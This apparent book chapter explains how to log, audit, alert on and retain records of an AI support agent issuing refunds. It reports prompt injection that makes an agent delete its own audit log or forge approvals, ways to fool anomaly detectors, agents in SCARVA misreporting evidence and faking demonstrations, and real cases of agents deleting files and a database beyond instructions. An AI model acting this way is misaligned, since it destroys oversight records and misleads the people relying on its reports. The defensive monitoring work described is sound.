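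The shop should probably keep enforcing ownership and the refund limits in code, have an automated reviewer check replies, and have the manager carefully review the two large refunds. The shop could also test her attention, as Anthropic tested its testers, by occasionally adding a fake request with an obvious fault, such as a refund for more than the order total, and making sure that approving it pays nobody. Even if she caught the first ten, her true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If she approved even one fake request, that would show that the shop shouldn't rely on her review alone.

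## What production logs must contain

The shop must record how the manager answers every refund request, including the fake ones, which can't test her attention without a record. Six months from now, an accountant may ask who authorized the $500 refund for the coffee machine. An engineer may want to know this afternoon why one ticket took fifty model requests. The prototype's single text file would serve both of them badly, because the accountant needs a few facts that nobody could have altered, while the engineer needs a lot of detail for a short time.

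### Four kinds of record

| Record | What it contains | Who uses it | Protection it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Totals over time, such as refunds per hour | Whoever is on duty | Little, if they include no names |
| Application logs | The software's messages about its own condition, such as a lost database connection | Engineers | Staff-only access |
| Traces | The linked steps of one agent run, with timings and often prompts and results | Developers fixing a fault | Tight access limits, because prompts contain customers' messages |
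| Audit records | Who or what did an action, and under which authority | Investigators, auditors, courts | Storage in which nobody can quietly change or delete an entry |

One refund can appear in the metrics, service logs, traces and audit records. It adds one to the hourly count in the metrics, and the refund service may log a slow connection while paying it. The trace links the refund to the other five tool calls on the ticket, and the audit record links it to the manager's approval.

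A trace makes a poor audit record, even though it often contains more detail. An audit record has to cover every refund, including the ones the shop refused, but companies commonly keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the shop kept one in ten, it would have traces for about four of its 40 daily refunds. Developers also need to be able to delete a trace, for instance after finding a password in it.

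### A record of one refund

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes logging eight groups of fields for each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, what the agent had read, which software versions were running, and which agent, if any, had delegated the work. A smaller record would be enough for low-risk actions, such as operating a coffee machine.

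| Field | Example | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:06:12 UTC | Little by itself |
| Run, step and operation number | Run 20931, step 5, operation 88417 | Little by itself |
| Agent | Support agent, release 3.2 | Nothing personal |
| User | Customer c-9f41 (a keyed hash) | The customer's identity, if the shop stored her name or number |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing personal |
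| Prompt version | Refund instructions, version 41 | Any secret that someone pasted into the instructions |
| Tool | Refund, version 7 | Nothing personal |
| Arguments | Hash of "order 8120, 50,000 cents, original card" | The customer, through her order |
| Policy decision | Ownership and balance checks passed; rule 12 requires approval | Fraud rules, if a customer obtained them |
| Approval and execution count | A-3117, staff member 4, use 1 of 1 | An employee's identity |
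| Result | Paid, receipt R-55102 | Card details or a key, if an error message repeats them |
| Cost | $500 refunded, $0.10 of model use so far | Little by itself |

The execution count shows an investigator whether two payments came from one approval or two. The prompt version may explain why refunds rose on Wednesday if someone edited the instructions on Tuesday. If the service changes the arguments before sending them, the log needs a hash of each version. For example, a bug might convert dollars to cents twice. The model's request would still be for $500, so only a record of what the service sent would reveal the mistake.

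The refund service should write this record as two entries, one before it contacts the payment service and one when the answer arrives, both with operation number 88417. The result isn't known before the payment, and adding it to the first entry later would require letting someone change old entries. If the second entry is missing, the outcome is unknown, as it is for an approval still marked Prepared.

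Separate fields also make records easier to search than free text. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and searched for a particular safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only that one. They chose the questions and compared their format with a plain log, so a good commercial tool would probably have done better than the text search. Still, a search for "refund" across a year of the shop's tool calls would return far too many matches.

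### Storing personal data separately

Most of the sensitive material about the refund is in the customer's complaint, the courier's report with her address, the prompt and the reply. An investigator may need some of this text. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping it in an encrypted or access-controlled store, with only a pointer and a hash in the audit record. The hash is a short value calculated from the text, which an investigator can use to confirm that the stored text hasn't changed. The shop removes passwords and keys before writing anything, so neither the store nor the audit record should contain them.

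An ordinary hash does little to hide a short number. If the shop has issued 10,000 order numbers, anyone can hash all 10,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes for identifiers. Calculating one requires a secret key, so an outsider who steals the records can't run the same search.

The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each action under its own key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read nothing else. Separate keys also let the company delete a customer's messages when their storage period ends without breaking the chain of hashes that protects the audit records. However, the company has to guard the key for the whole batch, because anyone who holds it can calculate all the others.

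### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the record, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. At the shop, it would work like this:

1. The refund service writes the record in a fixed format, so that the same facts always produce exactly the same text.
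2. It joins that text to the hash of the previous record and calculates the hash of the whole. The very first record uses a fixed starting value.
3. It stores the record with its new hash, which the next record will use.
4. An auditor later recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares each with the stored one.

Suppose an employee changes the $500 in record 1,000 to $50 to hide a loss. The record no longer matches its hash. If she replaces that hash too, record 1,001 no longer matches, and so on down the chain. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

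However, a computer can calculate millions of hashes a second, so an employee who can rewrite the whole file could rebuild every later hash almost instantly, and the result would pass the auditor's check. The chain protects the records only if someone else has a copy of a recent hash. The shop could send the latest hash to its accountant every hour. An employee could then secretly rewrite only the records made since the last copy, about 300 tool calls.

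Tampering with the newest record can also go undetected because no later record depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the final record each time. When they also stored a combined hash for each batch of 100 records, they detected every edit and deletion. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the check detected altered entries and forged signatures but not the deletion of entries from the end.

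A company could also keep two versions of its log, each with a valid hash chain, and show one to the auditor and the other to a customer. Bindschaedler's team detected this by publishing the batch hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 records, or about $20 a year for the shop. They consider this worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they both trust. For internal audits, they recommend a hash chain and storage that prevents overwriting, which is enough for the shop.

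### Missing and false records

A crash can remove the end of a chain without anyone tampering with it. If the database confirms that it has saved a record but crashes before the record reaches the disk, the refund goes out and its record disappears. After the restart, the chain is one record shorter and still valid.

Shaw tested a system called Oathpost, which saves each decision to disk before telling the agent whether it may act. He ran it 70 times, mostly with a fault such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or a full disk. He compared the chain of saved decisions with the calling program's own list of the answers it had received. None of the 125,112 decisions was missing. In five further runs, he changed one setting so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions, at least one in every run, yet all five chains still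 passed verification.

Shaw built both Oathpost and the checker, ran everything on one laptop and didn't test a power failure, so the perfect score may not hold for other systems. The seven lost decisions are more widely relevant, since any company that uses the faster database setting takes the same risk. The shop doesn't need the extra speed, because with the safe setting Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation, about 700 times the shop's rate.

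If the audit store is down, the shop should hold refunds but let order lookups continue, as it does when the rate-limit database fails. It should also note the gap in a local file. Oathpost can either hold actions or let them proceed. It lets them proceed by default, so a developer has to change the setting for refunds.

Even a complete list of decisions doesn't show which payments were made. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests received no answer although the chain contained a decision for them, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline. A cautious program would have refused to act in all those cases, leaving a record of permission for actions that never happened. This is another reason for the shop to record the result in a second entry.

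A chain also cannot reveal an action that never reached the logging code. If a former employee issues a refund with an old key, the shop's records contain no gap, because the refund service never handled the request. The shop can find such refunds by comparing its records each night with the payment company's list. Any refund that appears only on the payment company's list either bypassed the refund service or lost its record. With 40 refunds a day, the comparison takes a few seconds of computing and perhaps a few minutes of someone's time.

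A hash chain makes log entries hard to alter unnoticed, but it doesn't check whether they were correct when written. If a bug attaches the wrong customer to a refund, the chain preserves that error. Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can trust new entries after an attacker takes over the machine that writes the log. Earlier entries can still be verified if another machine has a copy or a recent hash.

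### The agent's access to its own records

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarize customer feedback. An attacker has hidden instructions in the feedback, and the model responds with a database command that deletes a table called "audit_log". If the agent's database account has permission to delete that table, the command also deletes the evidence of the attack.

Letting the agent add entries is dangerous too, because an injected instruction could make it falsely record that a manager had approved a refund. At the shop, the refund service should write the audit records through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent should have no access to that store. Shah and Kathrotia likewise have code in the harness write every record, since the model may misreport what it read or did. They admit that an attacker could still flood the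 harness with events or steer the agent towards an unlogged channel.

An attacker can also try to falsify what the harness records. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line of text defeated a simple check on where information came from in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to identify the source by the tool call that fetched the text. The harness should still record a ticket that begins "Message from the support manager" as a customer's ticket.

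AEGIS is a checkpoint between the model and its tools. It searches each call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns, applies the company's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It then signs a record of the decision and adds it to a hash chain. In its makers' tests, it blocked all 48 attacks, wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A refund to the wrong customer would probably match none of the patterns, so the shop would still need its ownership check. AEGIS also can't record calls that bypass its software. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that AEGIS records blocked and pending calls as well as successful ones. AEGIS also records full arguments and outputs, so the shop would have to protect the whole trail as customer data.

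### Why an agent's explanation isn't proof

The shop could require the agent to give a reason for each refund, such as "damaged in transit". Like the PocketOS agent's account of the deletion, this reason may help a developer investigate, but it is poor evidence of why the model acted.

*SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with an independent record of their actions. The agents had to decide whether known flaws in software libraries affected particular applications, while a monitor recorded every tool call, file access and web request. Some agents cited outside evidence that the monitor had no record of them retrieving. Some produced demonstrations that faked an attack's outcome without triggering the flaw. A person reading only the agents' reports could easily have believed them.

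The Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. Its designers say that reasoning text varies between models and versions and raises privacy concerns, and that a supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. The shop could keep any explanation in the trace, marked as unverified, and leave it out of the audit record.

Even an accurate record of what the agent read and did doesn't prove why it acted. If the agent read a ticket containing a suspicious sentence and then requested a bad refund, that sentence may have caused the request, or the model might have made it anyway. To find out, an engineer could replay the ticket in the test system, 20 times each with and without the sentence, and compare how often the model requests the refund. She would need the same model, prompt version and tool results, which is a good reason to log them.

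### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces and similar data, provides common names for the details of generative AI model calls. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span, the record of one step in a trace, for each model call. The span must name the operation and the provider. It should also include the model that answered and the number of tokens, including cached ones, from which the team could calculate the cost. Prompts and replies are not recorded unless a developer enables this, and the documentation warns that they are likely to contain personal data.

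The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026) lists changes in all five versions from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Older software keeps using the old names by default, so a search for the new name would miss its traces. The shop should record which version of the conventions each program uses.

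TinyFish, a company newsletter, points out that the conventions record an agent's name, number and version, but not who authorized it to act. Those fields are enough for a developer to trace a fault to a particular release. To answer the accountant's question about the $500, the shop would have to add its own approval fields or, better, keep a separate audit record with the same run number.

### Testing a fuller record

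Shah and Kathrotia measured how much difference such fields make. They built a layer of harness code that writes a record whenever information moves between the prompt, the conversation history, the agent's memory and the outside world. They then produced 120 normal runs and 120 runs with an injected fault, 20 for each of six kinds of fault. These included an approval that worked again after a rollback, a user's instruction that was lost when the harness summarized a long conversation, and a helper agent that exceeded its permissions.

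| What the checks could use | Faults caught (recall) | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| New records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New records, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so the checks flagged 42 normal runs in which the agent had permission to act as it did. At the shop, similar checks could flag both of the manager's approved refunds every day. The tool-only log raised no false alarms but missed most faults, many of which began in the agent's memory or in a summary. Ordinary code run on the new records missed only instructions lost through rewording in a summary, and the model caught most of those.

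Shah and Kathrotia injected the same kinds of fault that they had designed their records to capture, so a high score was likely, and the 98.3% doesn't estimate how many real failures the records would catch. The comparison does give good reason to record approvals, because without those records no check can tell an approved refund from an unapproved one. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence), which would mean ten false alarms a day on the shop's 400 tickets.

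They recommend logging tool calls and their approvals first, then the sources of information. This order suits the shop, whose short tickets rarely need summarizing. An agent that runs for days and keeps its own memory would need the other records much sooner. When the team removed the links showing where information came from, the share of faulty steps they could identify fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

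Writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer, and 81.6 microseconds for summarizing a conversation. These times exclude checks by a model, which are much slower. Records averaged 524 bytes overall and 711 bytes for tool calls, so a year of the shop's tool calls would fill about 620 megabytes. Keeping the final prompt from every ticket as well would take roughly nine gigabytes. Even that is cheap to store, so the shop's main reason to log less text is its customers' privacy.

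## Alerts on unusual tool-call rates

Nobody at the shop will read 2,400 tool-call records a day, but a program can count them and alert a person when the counts look unusual. The shop first has to define "unusual" by stating a baseline, which describes what normally happens over some period, such as "about five refunds an hour". An anomaly is a departure from that baseline.

An alert is only a reason for someone to investigate, because an anomaly isn't proof of harm. Refunds for the 60 faulty kettles would be a large anomaly, even though the shop owed the money. A refund to the wrong customer does harm but barely changes the hourly count.

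### Baselines and thresholds

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. The shop issues just under five unattended refunds an hour, so it might set an alert at 12 an hour. If refunds arrived independently of one another, chance alone would trigger the alert about once every 34 working days.

The alert should also count refund requests that the rate limiter blocks. Suppose a faulty agent requests one refund a second. The limiter allows the first ten immediately and then one every six minutes, so the twelfth payment goes out after 12 minutes. An alert that counts only payments would not go off until then, while one that counts every request would go off in about 12 seconds.

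A fixed threshold works badly when normal activity varies. If refunds doubled on Monday mornings, each of those hours would have about a one in four chance of a false alarm. Yet 11 refunds at 3 a.m., when the agent should be idle, would not trigger an alert. A seasonal baseline compares each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, which fixes both problems but requires several weeks of records.

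An alert based on a moving average compares today's total with the average for, say, the previous seven days. That average adjusts to gradual misuse as well as to the shop's growth. If bad refunds pushed the total up by 5% a day, each day would be only 21% above the average of the week before. An alert set at 50% above the average would never go off, though refunds would more than quadruple in 30 days. The shop should therefore also compare each week with a fixed period that staff have checked.

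Monitoring software often measures how far a rate is from normal as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average. With an average of 38 unattended refunds a day, random variation gives a standard deviation of about six, so a day with 57 would score about three. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a security system that calculates such scores separately for each person, device or service and also flags anything new for each one, such as a destination it has never contacted.

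Alerts based on ratios rather than raw counts avoid false alarms on busy days. The shop refunds about one ticket in ten, so 80 refunds would be unremarkable on a day with 800 tickets. More denials per call may mean that someone is testing injected instructions, while more retries per call suggest a failing service. Ratios are unreliable when the counts are small, since one denial in the day's first three calls is 33%. The shop could wait for 50 calls before calculating a ratio.

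### Why the shop should count tickets

The agent makes five tool calls a minute on average, and an alert at 15 sounds cautious. If single calls arrived independently, the number in a minute would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k calls is

e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / k!

The probabilities for 15 and above add up to about 0.023%. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so the shop could expect one false alarm every nine working days.

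But calls come six to a ticket. The shop receives 400 tickets a day, or 0.83 a minute. Suppose tickets arrive independently and each makes all six calls within the minute. Three tickets then make 18 calls and set off the alert. The chance of three or more tickets in a minute is

1 − e^(−0.83) × (1 + 0.83 + 0.83²/2) ≈ 5.2%

or 25 false alarms a day. The average and the threshold are the same as before, but there are about 230 times as many alarms. If the calls on a ticket were spread over several minutes, the true figure would lie somewhere in between.

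The shop could raise the threshold to 32 calls, a level that takes six tickets in the same minute to reach. This would bring false alarms back to one every nine working days, but it would also hide real faults. The table compares this threshold with an alert on the number of calls for a single ticket.

| Alert | False alarms | Time to notice a run making ten extra calls a minute | Time to notice a ticket stuck at one call a minute |
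|---|---|---|---|
| 15 calls in a minute | 25 a day | About two minutes, but among many false alarms | It doesn't stand out |
| 32 calls in a minute | One in nine working days | About 96 minutes on average | It doesn't stand out |
| 15 calls on one ticket | Depends on how many honest tickets run long | 90 seconds | 15 minutes |

The shop should therefore count calls per ticket to catch loops, and tickets per minute to catch surges in demand. An alert at six tickets a minute would have the same low false-alarm rate as the one at 32 calls, and the responder would know at once that the extra work came from customers. Real tickets don't arrive independently, since a delayed delivery van can bring 20 complaints in ten minutes, so she should still check these rates against the shop's own records.

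### False alarms across 100 series

Suppose a software company runs the same agent for 100 shops and monitors each shop's ticket rate separately. One false alarm per shop every nine working days adds up to about 11 a day. If one person handles them all, she will probably start dismissing them, as people do with approval prompts.

Raising each threshold from six tickets a minute to eight would cut the total to about one false alarm every seven or eight working days, but a shop's ticket rate would then have to reach nearly ten times its average to trigger an alert. The company could keep the lower threshold for refunds, where a missed fault costs more.

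The shops' tool-call rates also aren't independent. If the courier's tracking service fails, retries will rise at all 100 shops in the same minute and trigger 100 alerts with one cause. The company should group alerts that start together. It should also watch the total across all shops, because a faulty update might raise refunds everywhere by too little to set off any single shop's alert.

### What tests on recorded runs show

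No published study appears to have tested rate-based alerts on the live traffic of production agents. Researchers have mostly used recorded or simulated runs and rarely test rates alone. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that detectors combine timing with other signals, such as action order and data flow. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) uses 51 features of a run, ten of them about timing, including whether the run contains a burst of activity. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls.

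Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well fixed rules work on existing logs. They replayed recorded runs from public security benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules written in formal logic. No agent or model ran during the test. Each of their five rules required a matching approval before a risky action, such as a payment or deletion.

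In GPT-4o's runs on the AgentDojo benchmark, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22.0–37.8%). At that rate, the shop would have to look at 117 harmless tickets a day.

Much of this is due to the logs, which contain no approvals. AgentDojo's simulated user gives one instruction at the start and no further input, so nobody can approve the agent's actions, and a rule about unapproved payments flags every payment. In the banking tasks, where payments are routine, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

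The logs had no timestamps either, so the team couldn't test rate rules on them. But they wrote one that flagged the third operation of a device within six hours, and it worked on short logs they had made up to test it. This shows that MonPoly can apply such a rule, but not how often the rule would be right in practice.

More information in the logs allowed a narrower rule, which flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient hadn't appeared in earlier account data. This rule cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. The shop's logs contain approvals and times, so the shop can also set alerts for events that should never happen, such as a refund above $100 with no approval. Because the baseline for such an event is zero, one occurrence is enough to trigger an alert.

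Kekatos and colleagues call their general rules "a triage filter, not a gate", meaning the rules can help a person choose what to review but shouldn't block actions automatically. Even for triage, 117 harmless tickets a day would be too many for the shop.

### How rare attacks swamp an alert

A detector's accuracy in a study can be misleading because studies include so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if only 2% of runs were attacks.

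One detector used ten features of a run's behaviour, such as its length and the variety of tools called. It caught 79.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28.4% of other runs. At the shop, a 2% attack rate would mean eight hijacked tickets a day, and the detector would catch about six of them and flag 111 harmless ones. A second detector, which also counted how often the agent called each tool, still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

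*StepShield* (2026) found a similar problem with fixed rules, which caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the total, so 91% of the alerts were false. When a language model judged the runs instead, 60% of its alerts were correct, but that share would fall to about 26% if only 2% of runs were rogue.

Call counts also leave out much of the evidence of an attack. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless run. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that used tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments reached about 0.64, while those that used the text of the arguments and responses exceeded 0.89. In these attacks, the agent often called its usual tools with altered contents,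 much as a hijacked support agent might refund the wrong order. Zavrak used research benchmarks and left testing on real attack logs to future work.

Baselines can also stop working when the agent changes. Abbasi's team hid all the tool names from their second detector, as if every tool were new, and the share of harmless runs it flagged rose from 19% to 66%. The shop should expect to set its baselines again when it adds or renames a tool.

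An attacker may also be able to alter the measurements. The same detector relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned, and adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of attacks it caught from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't check whether the longer text would still have fooled the agent. The shop should prefer measurements that an outsider can't easily change, such as the number of refunds requested.

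Rate alerts therefore detect hijacked tickets poorly. They work better for loops, retry storms and bursts of refunds, where the number of calls is itself the problem.

### Responding to an alert

People may have very little time to act on an alert. In the AgentDojo test, the rules raised a warning before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, and the median warning came one call ahead. A person can't read an email and intervene between two tool calls, so if the shop wants alerts to prevent harm, code has to respond to them first.

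| Response | What happens at the shop | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The responder gets a message | A few minutes of her time |
| Slow | The limiter allows one refund every half hour | Some customers wait for their money |
| Pause writes | Refunds and replies wait in a queue, while order lookups continue | Nobody gets a refund or an answer |
| Revoke credentials | The authorization server refuses the agent's identity | Staff must restore access and restart tickets |
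| Stop | Every run ends | Staff must finish the open tickets by hand |

Slowing or pausing is easy to undo, so code can do it without waiting for a person, but the alert still has to be fairly reliable. If the alert at 15 calls a minute paused refunds for 15 minutes each time, its 25 false alarms could keep them paused for six hours of an eight-hour day. An attacker who knew the threshold could also trigger a pause, so the shop should let staff keep issuing refunds by hand.

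If someone outside the shop may be using the agent's identity, the responder should revoke its credentials. Revocation may not take effect at once, because tokens the agent already holds last up to five minutes, so she should pause the refund service first. If she stops the runs, she also needs to check any refund still marked Prepared, since the customer may already have the money.

Each alert needs a named responder, a backup and a deadline. The support manager could take alerts during working hours and the developer at other times. If neither acknowledges an alert within ten minutes, the refund service could pause automatically. Posting to a shared channel instead is less reliable because everyone can assume somebody else is dealing with the alert. Each alert should give the normal and current counts, the tickets involved and a link for pausing refunds. The agent should not be able to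 silence an alert or end a pause.

Dehghantanha lists time-to-contain among the measures for judging an agent's security. At the shop, this time determines how much money is lost. A faulty agent that used its whole refund allowance could pay out $1,200 in 15 minutes and use up the day's $2,000 budget in an hour. The shop can measure its time-to-contain by sending a test alert on a Saturday night and timing how long somebody takes to pause refunds. Before switching on a new alert, it should run the rule on last month's records and count how often the alert would have gone off.

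### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and the other news reports rely on the same account.

The agent was repairing software that analyses stock-options data, and had to rebuild a test copy of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the copy contained junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. During the clean-up, the agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted live files. It also destroyed the project's stored history. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first ten of 11 repair jobs had gone well, and that about 7,300 of the roughly 55,550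 deleted files were meant to be deleted. The agent told the developer about the damage afterwards.

An alert on tool-call rates would probably have missed the deletions described in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report. According to the report, they came from a clean-up script that the agent had written. Running a script can take a single tool call, whether it deletes one file or 50,000.

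A monitor that counted deleted files would have done better. The script removed about 540 files a second. An alert at 1,000 deletions would have gone off in two seconds, but the intended clean-up would have set it off too. A threshold of 10,000 would have allowed the clean-up and gone off after about 19 seconds, with about four fifths of the files still in place. To save them, the monitor would have had to kill the script, because blocking the agent's next tool call doesn't stop a program that is already running. An email would have helped only if the developer had read it and acted within the next minute or so.

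The better alert here would use a baseline of zero deletions in the live project and fire on the first one, because the developer had told the agent to leave that project alone. The monitor would have to record each file's real location, because a file reached through a junction appears to be inside the test copy.

### One destructive call

The PocketOS deletion took a single call, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, so it would not have shown up as an unusual call rate. A rule that alerts on new kinds of action might have flagged the agent's first deletion of a storage volume, but only as it happened.

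Such an alert becomes useful if the provider delays deletion. With a 48-hour delay, someone alerted on Friday evening can still cancel the deletion on Saturday.

### Slow misuse within normal rates

Suppose a fraudster obtains two false $30 refunds a day. The daily number of unattended refunds rises from 38 to 40, but it ordinarily varies by about six in either direction, so the increase won't trigger an hourly or daily alert.

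Adding up the excess over many days makes it easier to detect, but slowly. After n days, the false refunds total 2n, while the random variation in the total has a standard deviation of about 6.2√n. The excess reaches three standard deviations after about 85 working days, by which time the shop has lost around $5,100. This assumes the shop knows its true average exactly and nothing else changes for four months.

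Counting refunds for each payment card could reveal the fraud within days if the money keeps going to the same card, since few honest customers need three refunds in a month. A fraudster with many cards could avoid detection this way.

The random check of four unattended refunds a day would probably find the fraud sooner. Each day it has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two false refunds, and this rises to 88% over ten working days. Staff must then recognise the refund as false, so the shop needs to keep the customer's complaint and the courier's report at least until somebody has checked them.

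## How long to keep logs

The shop needs a retention period for the complaints and courier's reports that staff use to check refunds. This is the time it keeps a record before it must or may delete it. The slow fraud took about four months to show up in the totals, and by then a shop that deleted complaints after 30 days would have lost about three quarters of the evidence. But if the shop never deleted anything, a thief who copied its logs after five years could read 730,000 tickets.

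### Archives, backups, holds and deletion

An archive is a separate store for records that the shop still needs but rarely reads. Moving last year's approvals there doesn't delete them or restart their retention period. A backup is a copy used to restore a system after a loss. It contains everything that was in the system when the copy was made, including records due for deletion the next day. A legal hold is a duty to preserve certain records for a dispute or investigation, even if they would normally be deleted. Deletion means removing a record so that nobody can recover it, so hiding a ticket from the support screen doesn't count.

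Backups keep records past their scheduled deletion. Suppose the shop deletes prompts after 30 days and keeps each nightly backup for 35 days. A backup made on a prompt's last day lasts until day 65, so the shop should tell customers who ask that it keeps their messages for up to 65 days.

Restoring a backup can also bring deleted records back. If the shop deletes a customer's messages on Monday and restores Sunday's backup on Tuesday, the messages come back. The shop should keep a list of the deleted records' numbers outside the backup and repeat those deletions after every restore.

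### What a longer period costs

The table compares short audit records with full payloads, which contain the complete arguments, results and surrounding text of each call. It assumes 2,400 calls a day and 20 KB per full payload. For short records, it uses the 524-byte average from Shah and Kathrotia, which covers all record types, not only tool calls.

| Kept for | Short records | Full payloads | Tickets a thief could read in full |
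|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.04 GB | 1.4 GB | 12,000 |
| 180 days | 0.23 GB | 8.6 GB | 72,000 |
| 1 year | 0.46 GB | 17.5 GB | 146,000 |
| 5 years | 2.3 GB | 88 GB | 730,000 |

Cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte a month, so a year of full payloads would cost the shop less than a dollar a month. Cost matters more for agents that work from screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand recorded steps, which at the shop's volume could mean about 200 GB to a few terabytes a year. They suggest saving only the relevant part of each image, or only what changed since the last one, and blanking out personal details first.

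For the shop, the better reason to delete logs is the number of tickets a leak could expose, shown in the last column. Each extra month of logs adds 12,000 tickets, while the prompts in them become less useful. A developer fixing a fault usually wants last week's prompts, and by next year she will probably have changed the model and the instructions. Records of who approved a payment stay useful for much longer and expose much less. A single retention period for all logs would therefore be too long for the prompts or too short for the approvals.

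### The EU AI Act's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems. The requirement is spread over three articles and hasn't taken effect yet.

The first, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It sets no retention period and doesn't require the full text of every prompt. It specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems.

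Article 19, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, applies to providers, the companies that develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name. They must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. The deployer's duty doesn't cover logs held on a supplier's platform. In both articles, the six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

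The dates changed shortly before the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the wording of the three articles alone but postponed them:

- to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment;
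- to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

A system already in use on the relevant date must follow the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that regularly changes its agent's model and tools may soon lose that exemption. Technical detail is also still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

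The support agent probably isn't high-risk, because handling refunds isn't among the uses listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe it as exhaustive. But if the agent also decided which customers may pay in instalments, it could be assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list.

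According to the draft, asking the manager to approve each of those decisions wouldn't by itself take the agent off the list. Splitting the job between two agents wouldn't either, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system. According to the companion chapter on general principles, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

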